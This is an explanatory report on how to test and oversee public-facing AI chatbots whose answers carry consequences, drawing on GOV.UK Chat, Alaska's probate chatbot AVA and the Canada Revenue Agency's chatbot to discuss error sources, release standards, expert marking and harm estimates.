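# Evidence and Oversight for AI Chatbots Whose Answers Have Consequences

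## How these chatbots work and how their answers go wrong

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Companies, government departments, courts and health services now offer chatbots to the public alongside, and sometimes instead of, their phone lines and web pages. A wrong answer about opening hours wastes a trip, but other wrong answers do more damage. A *consequential answer* is one that a user may act on and that can lead to a loss of money, rights, health or safety if it is wrong.

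Most answers with consequences concern everyday matters. The Open Data Institute, a British research body, asked a range of language models about public services. One reply gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment tax deadline without establishing which return the charity had to file. Another wrongly excluded anyone who receives other benefits for a child from Guardian's Allowance, which is for people raising a child whose parents have died. Air Canada's chatbot led a passenger to believe that he could claim a bereavement fare after flying, and New York City's business chatbot wrongly indicated that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. In probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property, someone may ask which form transfers the title of a relative's car. When people ask about symptoms, the error to fear is under-triage, which means advising someone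 to wait when they need care now. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found under-triage in 8% to 22% of answers to high-risk respiratory questions, depending on the model.

People ask chatbots questions whose answers have consequences. When the UK government widened access to its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in May 2026, early users had asked it more than 15,000 questions, and demand was strongest on tax, driving and transport, and benefits, according to Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026).

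### The model, the service and the organisations behind them

Older chatbots work from a script. Staff write the answers in advance, and the program picks one by matching keywords or leading the user through menus. It can pick a wrong or outdated answer, but staff can check every answer before any user sees it. A generative chatbot composes new text for each question using a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which word comes next. Usually nobody reads the answer before the user does, and the organisation can check only a sample of what the chatbot might write.

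The model is one part of the service, which also includes the organisation's instructions, a store of documents, a search program, filters and the screen on which the answer appears. Evidence about a model is therefore weak evidence about a service. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Open Data Institute's examples. It used a benchmark built from the government's website to test models on their own, some of them small, with no official page to consult. A service may avoid those errors by finding the right page, but it may also add others if its search returns the wrong one.

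A chatbot usually involves several organisations, including the *deploying organisation*, which offers it to users, and a *supplier*, which provides the model or the finished chatbot. For GOV.UK Chat, the deploying organisation is the Government Digital Service, Anthropic supplies the model and Amazon hosts it, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, the official transparency record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Alaska's state courts offer a probate chatbot, AVA, which LawDroid built on OpenAI's models. LawDroid's founder told NBC News that he expects to keep checking AVA as suppliers release new models and retire old ones (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, 2026). A court chatbot's answers can therefore change because of a supplier's commercial timetable, even if the court changes nothing.

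### From question to decision

AVA and GOV.UK Chat both use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system finds relevant documents and the model then writes an answer from them. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, call this the dominant design for systems whose answers must draw on outside documents. They sort its errors into sixteen types according to the step that causes them. Their list covers only the steps between having the documents in place and the model finishing its answer, so it leaves out the stages before and after, which involve the public.

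A chatbot's answer can go wrong because the question is ambiguous. If the treasurer of a small charity types "When is our tax return due?", the deadline depends on the charity's legal form, which the treasurer has not given, probably without realising that it matters. A person on a helpline would ask, but a chatbot may answer for the most common case, as one model did in the Open Data Institute's test. Ambiguous questions can also lead to *hallucination*, a statement by the model that is false or has no support in its sources. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the Government Digital Service saw a few hallucinations in its first prototype, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Earlier messages also affect how a chatbot interprets a question. The official help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), advises users to clear old chats before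 changing the subject to get more accurate answers.

Many services classify a user's message before they search for an answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes software that labels each message as, for example, a greeting, a request for advice, or a question that published guidance can answer. Before that, the software rejects any message that appears to contain an email address, a phone number or a payment card number. This protects privacy, but the card check looks for sixteen digits in a row, so it would presumably also reject a message containing a sixteen-digit reference number.

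The search then runs over a prepared copy of the organisation's pages. For GOV.UK Chat, DSIT says the copy holds about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages, because a filter removes document types likely to contain personal data. The publishing system updates the copy whenever staff publish or revise a page. Other services may refresh theirs less often. If the page the treasurer needs is missing or outdated, the answer will be wrong even if every later step works perfectly. Copying a page quickly doesn't help if the department hasn't revised it. Majithia and colleagues expected the model answers in their benchmark to start going out of date almost at once, because government guidance changes constantly.

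Before any search, software cuts the pages into passages. Cuts in the wrong place separate a rule from the words that show whom it covers. In an example from Leung and colleagues, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search program scored it as barely relevant and left it out. A filing deadline cut off from the heading "Charitable trusts" could be missed in the same way, which is why GOV.UK Chat's engineers keep each passage with its headings.

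The search program converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages closest to the question. Often a second program ranks these again and passes only the top few to the model. Retrieving the wrong passage can reverse the answer. In one of Leung and colleagues' tests, the question was which of two convicted people had the longer sentence. One had eight years and the other four, but the passage with the eight-year sentence ranked too low to reach the model. The answer named the person with four years and added that the other person's sentence did not appear in the material provided. A user who missed that remark would have been misled.

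Next the model writes the answer from the question, the passages and its instructions. The best-known error at this step is the unsupported statement. Early versions of AVA suggested that people look for legal help through the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school, and AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material. The project team told NBC News that they had this problem with every model they tried. In subtler cases, the model treats missing information as a negative answer. Leung and colleagues asked how much a company had raised in a certain month, which the documents did not show, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing.

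An omitted condition is harder to spot, since every sentence in the answer may be true. Government pages are written for everyone, so they are full of conditions, such as one rule for people under 18 and another for people who are not British citizens. A short, friendly summary can leave out the one condition that applies to the person asking. This is why *accuracy* (whether the statements are correct) and *completeness* (whether the answer includes everything the user needs to act correctly) are separate measures. Stacey Marz, who runs the administration of Alaska's courts, told NBC News that people could be harmed by acting on an answer that is "not accurate or not complete".

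The model may also decline to answer when it should have answered. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that models tend to refuse questions they could have answered correctly when all the retrieved documents are irrelevant. If the service must stick to official pages, the model is right to decline in that situation, and the fault lies with the search. The user sees only that a public body did not give an answer that is on its own website. Models without retrieval make the opposite mistake and answer when they should decline. Majithia and colleagues put at least 500 questions to each of eleven such models, and none declined as many as 2% of them.

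The share of errors that come from searching rather than writing varies by system. In the research system that *FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes, failed retrieval caused 32.5% of errors, and in another 31.0% the model had the right evidence but still wrote a flawed answer. Most of the rest came from the parts of the system that judge whether it has found enough evidence. The test questions were trivia and multi-step puzzles, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to tax questions, but they do suggest that better search alone will not eliminate a chatbot's errors.

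In the last step, the user reads the answer, and may misread or reject it even when it is correct. The treasurer may mistake a general rule for a ruling on this particular charity, or stop reading before the exception. Long answers probably make misreading more likely. In Majithia and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average score but made about 17 more separate claims per answer than the reference answer contained, and the Open Data Institute worries that such replies overwhelm people with unrelated information. Users may also disbelieve a correct answer. When Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people chatbot advice on common symptoms, 30% disagreed that a correct answer about a child with a high fever was accurate.

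### Why fluent wording hides errors

A language model produces fluent, orderly prose whether or not the content is right, so readers lose a cue that works tolerably well with people. An unsure clerk, for example, tends to hesitate or ask a colleague. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) measured how much readers notice chatbot errors. Each of 5,151 American adults saw one chatbot answer, correct or incorrect, about caring for a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The incorrect drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and of incorrect ones at 3.63. Among participants who also saw a signal of the chatbot's confidence, ratings differed about as much between high and low confidence as between correct and incorrect answers.

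Denecke and Gabarron's results are more hopeful in one respect, because their participants trusted wrong advice less than right advice, by about two points on a seven-point scale. But for the hardest case, a headache with disturbed vision, 36% still rated the wrong advice accurate, and participants generally found the chatbot confident even when its wording was tentative. The study is small, and Denecke and Gabarron decided which advice was correct without a clinician. Readers' existing knowledge may explain the difference between the two studies, since many people have had heartburn but few know the dose of labetalol. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) also found that background knowledge strongly affected which answers people trusted, and that their trust did not always match the quality of the answers. This is a problem for consequential questions, which people tend to ask because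 they do not know the answer.

The wording of a hallucinated answer may give a faint signal that it is wrong. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) perceived hallucinated answers as less confident than genuine ones, though more confident than refusals. People can miss such a weak signal when they trust the provider. In the first GOV.UK trial, some users dismissed the risk of inaccuracy because the answers came from GOV.UK. Most services now print links under each answer and ask people to check them, but only 14 of the 1,000 AI users surveyed by Warren and colleagues said they always verify what a chatbot gives them.

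### Why the same question gets different answers

Two people can type the same words into a chatbot and get different answers. The model builds each answer one word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software chooses one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always chooses the most likely word, which should make the answer repeatable.

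In practice, a model set to temperature zero often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different total. When two possible next words are nearly tied, that difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and everything after that word can change too. The lab got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs at temperature zero, a result that *GYROval* (2026) recounts. It got all 1,000 to match only by using specially written software that slows the system down. Some models ignore the temperature setting altogether. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found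 this with DeepSeek's R1, which reached the same correct answer by differently worded routes in two runs of one prompt.

When a chatbot is asked the same question again, a change in wording is harmless, but sometimes the substance changes too. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions drawn from real court cases. The models' answers sometimes changed which side should win, even at temperature zero. Those models are now old, and the questions were chosen to be hard. In July 2026, Xiao and colleagues tested three current chatbots on questions closer to what patients ask. They put 150 respiratory questions to each chatbot twice, several days apart. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1.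 Some of the inconsistency may not be due to chance, because a supplier can change a system from one week to the next without users seeing it. Whatever the cause, a correct answer during testing does not guarantee that a patient who later asks the same question will get a correct one.

The people harmed will not always complain either. Majithia and colleagues call the consequences of misinformation here "likely invisible". For example, a carer who wrongly reads that she cannot get Guardian's Allowance does not apply, and no office keeps a record of the claim she never made. An organisation that offers a chatbot to the public therefore has to decide what evidence is enough before release, how it will learn of errors afterwards, and which practices reduce the harm.

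## Deciding what must be shown before release

Before an organisation can show that a chatbot is fit for release, it has to say what the chatbot is fit for. For AVA, the Alaska courts' probate chatbot, a testable claim would be that this version, with its current model and its current copy of the court's web pages, gives people handling an estate without a lawyer correct and complete information about Alaska's probate procedure, and declines to answer anything else. "AVA is accurate" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the version, the users or the subject. If the court changes the model, the audience or the range of questions, it needs new evidence. *Release criteria*, the results fixed in advance that a chatbot must reach before users get access, mean little without a claim this specific.

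### The validity case

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose that institutions write a *validity case* before they rely on AI in matters that affect people's rights or opportunities. It sets out the evidence for each claim that people will rely on, including claims implied by what a screen shows or a member of staff says. In their main example, hiring, a model may accurately predict how long employees stay, but that accuracy does not justify an employer in reading a low score as a sign of laziness. Similarly, a chatbot's accurate account of a benefit rule does not establish that the person asking qualifies, because that depends on facts the chatbot may never have asked for.

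Mukundan and colleagues ask for three kinds of validity in addition to a good test score. *Construct validity* means that the test measures what the organisation says it measures. A probate test that ignores conditions missing from an answer measures accuracy but not completeness. *Internal validity* means that the results support the conclusion in the setting tested. They may not if developers tuned the chatbot on the test questions. *External validity* means that the conclusion carries over to real use. If lawyers wrote all the test questions in correct legal terms, the results may not hold for people who don't know the word "probate".

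The validity case answers seven questions. The table applies them to a probate chatbot such as AVA.

| Question | What a court would have to show |
|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Exactly what information the chatbot provides, to whom and about which procedures |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | Who marked the test answers, against what, and whether a missing condition counted as an error |
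| What could undermine the inference? | Whether developers had already tuned the chatbot on the test questions, and which answers depend on facts the user may not give |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | That the test questions resemble what bereaved relatives type, and that such people took part in testing |
| What reliance is justified? | What a user can safely do on the strength of an answer alone, and how the chatbot compares with existing help |
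| Who must answer a challenge? | Named people at the court and the supplier, and a way for users to get a wrong answer corrected |
| When must reliance change? | Which errors, complaints or model updates trigger a new test, and who can switch the chatbot off |

The supplier provides evidence of what its system can do in general, and the deploying organisation has to justify the local use. An assessor then checks whether the evidence supports the claim. Mukundan and colleagues want that assessor to be independent where errors would be severe or where the institution has a motive to pass its own product. The assessor can reach four findings:

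- If the claim has no defensible meaning, the organisation must reword or withdraw it.
- If the claim makes sense but the evidence is too thin, the organisation must gather more, narrow the use or hold back.
- If the evidence supports a limited use, the organisation may offer that use and no other, with enforceable restrictions and monitoring.
- If the evidence contradicts the claim, the organisation must suspend the affected use, find out how far the fault reaches and reconsider decisions already made.

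Thin evidence does not rule out a supervised trial, which an institution can authorise separately.

The validity case has no fixed pass mark. Mukundan and colleagues hold that no accuracy threshold suits every system, so the assessor must justify one each time. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether different assessors would reach consistent decisions. Two competent assessors could read the same results for AVA and disagree about whether to release it.

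### An acceptance test with fixed numbers

The team behind King and colleagues (2026), *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, wanted a pass mark because they had an actual decision to make. At the University of Utah they had added a ChatGPT-based component to a text-message service that helps people quit smoking. It did well in early tests, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and the developers wanted to release it. The project's leaders were still uneasy and asked for a concrete benchmark. The procedure that came out of this has six steps:

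1. A language model other than the one inside the chatbot lists 25 topics that users might ask about. Using a different model guards against the tendency of models to favour their own output.
2. The same outside model writes four questions on each topic, and experts replace any that seem unrealistic or redundant.
3. The team puts the 100 questions to the chatbot in random order, at most ten per conversation, so that earlier messages can affect later answers as they would in use.
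4. At least three experts, including one who had no part in building the chatbot, independently mark each answer as problematic or not.
5. The chatbot passes if two or more experts flag no more than 5 of the 100 answers. The experts must also agree with one another well enough, which means at least 0.80 on a scale that allows for chance agreement. If the chatbot fails, the team revises it and starts again, normally with new questions, since a chatbot revised against old ones may do well on those and no others.
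6. If it passes, the team repeats the process with 50 off-topic questions, which the chatbot should turn away. Here the experts may flag no more than two answers.

A single expert can stop the process over a serious safety concern, even if the others saw nothing wrong. The project's leaders then review the answer. If they agree it is dangerous, the developers revise the chatbot and the test begins again.

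In English, the experts flagged 3 of the 100 answers and 2 of the 50 off-topic ones, so the chatbot passed. In Spanish, only 68 of 100 answers were acceptable, and agreement among the experts was 0.45. Some of the documents behind the Spanish version were still in English, and a model had translated the test questions. The team sent that version back for revision. Although both versions came from the same project and used the same underlying model, a general statement that the chatbot "passed testing" would have been false for the Spanish version.

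King and colleagues call their numbers practical starting points and say clinical services may need stricter ones. Passing does not replace ethics review or testing with users.

A tax or probate team should adapt the definition of a problematic answer before using it. The basic version covers harmful made-up information, biased language, encouragement of physical harm and answers outside the chatbot's remit, but not answers that leave out a condition. The safety override also works only if testing happens to produce a dangerous answer.

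### Alaska's probate chatbot

Alaska's courts began with a stricter aim for their chatbot. "We need to be 100% accurate," Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, told NBC News. On other technology projects, she tells her staff to release a basic version and improve it later, but she held the chatbot to a higher standard because a bad answer could do harm.

The court wanted a low-cost counterpart to its family law helpline, on which court employees give free guidance. The National Center for State Courts provided an initial grant. The work was due to take three months but took more than fifteen. The team removed condolences from the chatbot's answers because people who tried early versions were tired of hearing them. A harder problem was that the chatbot made things up, as with the non-existent law school.

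The team wrote 91 questions to check AVA's answers. According to the Court Leader's Advantage Podcast (2026), team members put each question to AVA, recorded the reply and judged its accuracy and clarity, and LawDroid then refined the system. Running 20 questions cost about 11 cents under one set-up, but people had to read every answer. The full test took too long, so the team cut it to 16 questions. Jeannie Sato, who directs the courts' access to justice services, told NBC News that the shorter set included questions AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions likely to come up often.

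The 16-question short list in Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026) includes "Which creditors do I pay first?" and how to sell a dead father's car. It omits some difficult questions from Court Leader's longer list, such as which district to file in and whether a father's unsettled estate must go through probate before the mother's. Sixteen questions are too few to estimate the error rate with much precision. The team had also already used these questions, as part of the longer list, to improve AVA. They are a sensible check that an update has not brought back old faults, but weak evidence of how AVA will handle new questions.

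The court also narrowed its goal. Marz said the team had hoped to replicate what human facilitators do, but was no longer confident that a chatbot could, because of inaccurate and incomplete answers. AVA opened to the public in January 2026. According to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, it provides only information from the court's own pages about Alaska probate. AVA cannot tell users what to do in their case. The court warns users that AVA may make mistakes and asks them to check the linked pages.

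Narrowing the use is one response that Mukundan and colleagues prescribe when evidence is thin, and it was better than releasing AVA as a substitute for a facilitator. But users may not narrow their questions to match. The court's test list includes "What type of probate case do I need?", and anyone who asks that wants to know about their own case. Users are also asked to check the pages, but few AI users have that habit. According to the FAQ, which gives no accuracy figure, the court keeps transcripts and may invite outside organisations to audit the answers and publish a report.

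### Three standards for release

Marz gave the best argument for near-perfect accuracy. Users often cannot detect an error, and a later correction does not help a family that has already paid the wrong creditor. But no affordable test can tell a perfect chatbot from one that is wrong once in a thousand answers. An organisation can also raise accuracy by making the chatbot decline more often, which lowers its *answer rate*, the share of in-scope questions that it answers. Delaying release also has a downside, because people who cannot use the chatbot must get their answers elsewhere.

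A chatbot that answers 657,000 questions with 99.9% accuracy still gives 657 wrong answers. A plain accuracy target also counts a wrong office address and a wrong filing deadline as equally bad, so it gives no special protection against rare, severe errors. It is reasonable to require near-perfect accuracy on a short list of dangerous questions, but requiring it for every answer either prevents release or becomes a rule that no one enforces.

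Another standard is that the chatbot should do at least as well as its *comparator*, meaning whatever users would otherwise rely on, such as a call centre, a web search or a general-purpose chatbot. This standard is appealing because it compares real options. If the phone line gives worse answers than the chatbot, holding back the chatbot harms the people who have to phone instead. Mukundan and colleagues likewise want institutions to compare feasible alternatives and to examine human procedures as closely as automated ones.

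The call centres of the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), the country's tax authority, show how a chatbot's apparent advantage depends on the way the existing service is measured. Canada's Auditor General found that the centres answered 17% of general questions about individual tax accurately. The CRA's *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training* (2025) points out that this figure came from 50 calls, and general questions are harder than most. The CRA's *100-day Service Improvement Plan* reports over 90% accuracy in the agency's own review of more than 100,000 calls a year, and says general questions make up 20% of calls. François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, told MPs that the two methods lead to different figures, according to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Evidence* (2026). A chatbot with 90% accuracy would be about five times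 as accurate as the phone line by the Auditor General's figure, but no better by the CRA's. To compare them fairly, the agency would have to put the same questions to both and mark the answers in the same way.

If the phone line is often wrong, matching its accuracy is also too low a standard. Experts quoted in CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) called it risky for the agency to turn to AI while its own staff struggled to give accurate answers. A chatbot that is always available may also attract questions that people would never have phoned about, so it could match the phone line's error rate and still give more wrong answers in total, along with more right ones. Even when error rates are equal, the mistakes can differ in severity. A clerk who misremembers a threshold may still notice that a caller is about to miss a deadline, so the comparison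 should count severe errors separately.

The remaining standard requires more evidence where errors would do more harm. Mukundan and colleagues would set the required evidence according to how severe errors are, whom they affect, whether anyone can reverse them and what alternatives exist. An organisation could then release answers about office hours while holding back answers about appeals. Assessors can mark answers for harm as well as accuracy. In a study by Draelos and colleagues that Mukundan and colleagues cite, a physician-led assessment classed between 5% and 13% of answers to patients' questions as unsafe, depending on the chatbot.

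A severity-based threshold is the only one of the three standards built for rare, severe errors, but it is demanding to apply. A test of 100 questions cannot show that severe errors occur less than once in a thousand answers. Severity also depends on the user as well as the question, since the same answer about a tax deadline may be harmless to one person and lead to a penalty for another. In high-volume services, an organisation using this standard may tolerate small errors that add up to a large loss. On balance, this standard is the best foundation, provided the organisation also checks that the chatbot is no worse than the comparator and estimates the total harm.

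### Estimating the harm

A simple formula gives that estimate:

**Expected harm = number of questions × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers acted on unchecked × average loss per wrong answer acted on**

The Canada Revenue Agency's generative chatbot took more than 657,000 questions in over 445,000 sessions from 23 February to 30 April 2026, according to the agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). Before release, the agency measured the chatbot's accuracy at about 90%. If that rate held, about 65,700 answers were faulty, or about 980 a day.

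The public learned of the 90% figure from *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025), a National Post report of 12 December 2025. Nardi took it from documents the government had tabled in Parliament that week. They were very likely the 8 December reply to a written House of Commons question about how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly and how the agency measured accuracy. The figure is therefore the agency's own, and Nardi's report does not give the number of test questions or the marking rule. It is separate from the agency's 90% figure for phone calls.

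Nobody outside the agency can tell whether the rate held. The chatbot's scope was growing around the time of its release. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) describes a plan to expand the chatbot's source material from 6,000 web pages to over 18,000 by early November 2025. By December it was also taking more complex business questions, according to the agency's *CRA responsiveness doubled as the 100-Day Service Improvement Plan reaches completion* (2025). A rate measured on one range of pages and questions may not apply to a wider one.

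The last two terms are unknown, and the total depends heavily on them. If users acted on one in ten of the faulty answers without checking and lost C$20 each time, the total would be about C$131,000. If they acted on half and lost C$200 each time, it would be C$6.6 million, fifty times as much, even though the chatbot's accuracy was the same.

An average loss can also hide the worst cases. Canadians must file a tax return to receive the Canada Groceries and Essentials Benefit, which is worth up to C$1,890 this year for a family of four. In the lower estimate, users act on 6,570 faulty answers. If 66 of those answers each led a family of four to miss the full benefit, they would cause about as much loss as all the others at C$20 each. An organisation should apply the formula separately to each kind of question and add up the results. For health advice, where a faulty answer may lead to a death,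 it should count severe errors separately instead of averaging them with wasted trips.

The agency told Parliament that it could not determine exactly how many questions the chatbot had answered correctly without reviewing every transcript. An exact count would require that, but experts could estimate the share by marking a random sample. The agency already reviews more than 100,000 phone calls a year.

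## Testing answers against questions marked by experts

Before release there are few real conversations to sample, so an organisation has to collect questions and work out the right answers itself. This fixed collection of questions with agreed correct answers is called a *test set*. Developers put the questions to the chatbot, and experts mark the replies. The choices they make in this process can change the score by ten points or more, even if the chatbot stays the same.

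### Choosing the questions

The best source of test questions is what people have already asked in helpline calls, website searches and earlier pilots, because members of the public don't write like officials. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test by the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public. One of LITRG's questions to GOV.UK Chat was whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to "give you back my heating payment". The question doesn't use the benefit's name, Winter Fuel Payment, and mentions only one kind of income. A test set written in correct official language would miss both difficulties.

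A random sample from the logs includes common questions in about the right proportions but can miss rare ones altogether. If one question in 2,000 concerns a particular dangerous topic, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Experts therefore need to list the dangerous topics and add questions on each. The added questions should have their own score. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95% of 800 ordinary questions and 70% of 200 dangerous ones. The combined score is 90%, which describes neither group. If dangerous topics made up 1% of real questions, that score would also understate everyday accuracy, which would be nearly 95%.

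A team without logs can write test questions from its own pages. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* to compare the official chatbot on Portugal's public services portal with one they had built. They picked passages from across the site and wrote a question that each passage answers, such as how to report an archaeological find. The resulting 125 pairs covered every theme on the portal, but each question could be answered from a single passage. Real questions often need two pages or concern something that no page covers, so a chatbot will probably score better on a test set of this kind than it would on real questions.

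A test set also needs questions that the chatbot should decline. Branco and colleagues added 12 off-topic questions, such as a request for a cod recipe. Another nine sounded like questions about public services but had no answer on the site, such as how to book a vet through the national health service. These are harder to decline, because a chatbot that turns away the recipe request may still assemble a plausible procedure for booking a vet from pages about seeing a doctor. The team then prepared a wordier version of each of the 146 questions. In one, the user finds some very old-looking objects while out for a stroll. Rewording shows whether a chatbot can pick the question out of a story, but it adds no new subject matter.

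Developers who see every question may end up tuning the chatbot to the test, so teams usually split the test set in two. The developers use one part freely, and someone else keeps the other from them until they think the chatbot is ready. All wordings of a question have to go into the same part, or developers will in effect have seen some of the held-back questions.

GOV.UK Chat's developers accept the reasoning behind this. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat*, they rule out fixes aimed at particular queries, because every improvement has to work across hundreds of thousands of pages. In its transparency record, the Government Digital Service describes private sets of user questions, each paired with an "ideal answer". It uses these sets to evaluate the chatbot but not to train the model. It also uses them for "iteration", so the developers have presumably seen at least some of the questions. The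 team does not describe any other set that its developers could not see.

### Reference answers and marking rules

A reference answer works best as a list of facts, because markers can check a list more consistently than they can compare two pieces of prose. For the heating question, the list might be:

- Some pensioners have to pay back the Winter Fuel Payment because of their income.
- What counts is total taxable income, including income other than the pension.
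- The threshold is £35,000.
- A £33,000 pension therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the user must add any other income.

Each fact needs a date and a source so someone can revise it when the rules change. For GOV.UK Chat, content designers wrote example answers for comparison, and specialists at HMRC, the UK tax authority, scored the chatbot's accuracy, according to the Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

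GOV.UK Chat's reply to the heating question began "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." It later suggested checking whether the user's income was over the threshold. A marker who judges each statement separately would fail the first, because whether it is true depends on facts the user hadn't given. Another marker might pass the whole answer because it includes the condition. LITRG judged it partly correct but potentially misleading, since a reader may stop after the first line. Markers need a rule for such cases before they begin. Under that rule, an answer should probably fail if its opening could lead the user to do the wrong thing, whatever comes later.

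Accuracy and completeness need separate marks. The Government Digital Service measures "factual precision" and "factual recall" in its automated tests. Precision usually means the share of the answer's statements that are correct, and recall means the share of the reference facts that the answer includes. An answer that makes three statements, all true, but covers only two of four reference facts has 100% precision and 50% recall.

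The consumer organisation Which? got an answer of this kind when it asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The chatbot correctly said that the first £1,000 is tax-free and gave the reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction. A landlord with a large mortgage could badly underestimate the bill even though nothing in the answer was false. The essential facts should therefore be marked in the reference answer. Otherwise a chatbot can raise its recall by including everything it finds, even if readers then miss the essential condition in a long answer.

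The marking rule must also define what counts as true. For GOV.UK Chat, a fact is accurate if GOV.UK supports it. This is a reasonable check, but an answer can pass and still mislead if the page itself is wrong or too general. The chatbot draws on general guidance and not on HMRC's manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). When LITRG asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot answered that it would not, but a gift generally counts as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax. LITRG marked that answer against the tax rules, and at least some of an organisation's own markers should do the same, because comparing answers only with the website cannot reveal gaps in the website.

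Markers should also grade how much harm each faulty answer could do, so that the organisation can apply a severity-based release standard.

### When experts disagree

In double marking, two experts mark the same answers without seeing each other's marks. This can reveal disagreement behind identical scores. Suppose each expert fails 10 answers out of 100, so both report 90% accuracy, but only five answers are failed by both. Accuracy is 85% if one expert's objection is enough to fail an answer, and 95% if both must object.

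These experts agree on 90 of the 100 answers, which sounds reassuring. But two people who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The University of Utah team behind the quit-smoking chatbot required a score of 0.80 on a measure that also allowed for chance.

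A third expert can settle the disputed answers, but the team should first ask why the experts disagreed. One of them may have been careless, the marking rule may be vague, or the question itself may be the problem. The consumer group Which? asked GOV.UK Chat whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, and the chatbot answered that they don't. The answer is right because tax starts on the next penny, but Which? thought it could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions begin. Two careful markers could easily disagree about whether to accept it. If specialists with plenty of time cannot agree on the correct answer, the chatbot probably shouldn't give one without qualification.

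Double marking is expensive. A team that cannot afford it throughout could double-mark a random portion and every answer on a dangerous topic.

### How the Government Digital Service tested GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat has one of the fuller public accounts of testing for a government chatbot. Its developers set six criteria, which they list in *Developing GOV.UK Chat*:

- **Groundedness:** the answer keeps strictly to the GOV.UK content that the search found.
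- **Relevance and answer rate:** the answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly.
- **Factual accuracy:** GOV.UK supports every fact in the answer.
- **Factual completeness:** the answer includes all the necessary details.
- **Reliability:** the chatbot performs and answers consistently.
- **Reputational safety:** the team limits the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content.

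Each revision had to improve at least one of the six criteria without making another worse, but none of the criteria measures how much harm an error could do to the user. The developers also test parts of the system separately. The Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat-evaluation* describes a tool that runs a set of inputs through one component and compares the results with the expected ones, which helps to locate a fault.

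The Government Digital Service published the main results in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The first pilot began on the website in November 2024, when 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. The team reviewed and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs. In the second pilot, in October 2025, 641 people asked the chatbot 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. The team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half the total.

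Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, and the chatbot now answers 88% of in-scope questions. The marking rule appears strict, because assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The Government Digital Service says that inaccurate answers often deal with some but not all of what the user asked, so a looser rule could have counted many of them as correct.

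The 14-point rise is hard to interpret. Lord Vallance, a science minister, told the House of Lords that answers in the first user test, in November 2023, were accurate 80% of the time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). That is higher than the "earliest benchmark" of 76%. Perhaps the team later tightened its marking rule, or the two figures come from different questions. Either would be a legitimate reason for the difference, but without knowing the reason, people outside the team can't tell how much of the rise comes from a better chatbot. During this period, the team also changed supplier from OpenAI to Anthropic and revised its search and its instructions to the model.

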